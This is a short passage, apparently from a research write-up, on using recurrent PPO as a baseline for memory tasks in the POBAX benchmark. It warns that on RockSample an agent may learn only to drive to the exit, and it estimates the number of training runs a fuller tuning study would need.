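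Recurrent PPO with a GRU is still a sensible baseline. It beats the memoryless agent on every POBAX task, and Tao and colleagues recommend settings for each. But on RockSample, the same kind of agent may learn only to drive to the exit, so a new method that beats it there has not necessarily improved memory. Comparing both scores with the return for driving straight to the exit would show whether the baseline had learned the task.

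A more reliable ranking would require much more computing. Tuning POPGym's 13 networks on the 11 POBAX tasks would take 17,160 training runs, using 24 combinations of settings and five seeds for each combination. Another 4,290 runs would give each network 30 final runs per task.
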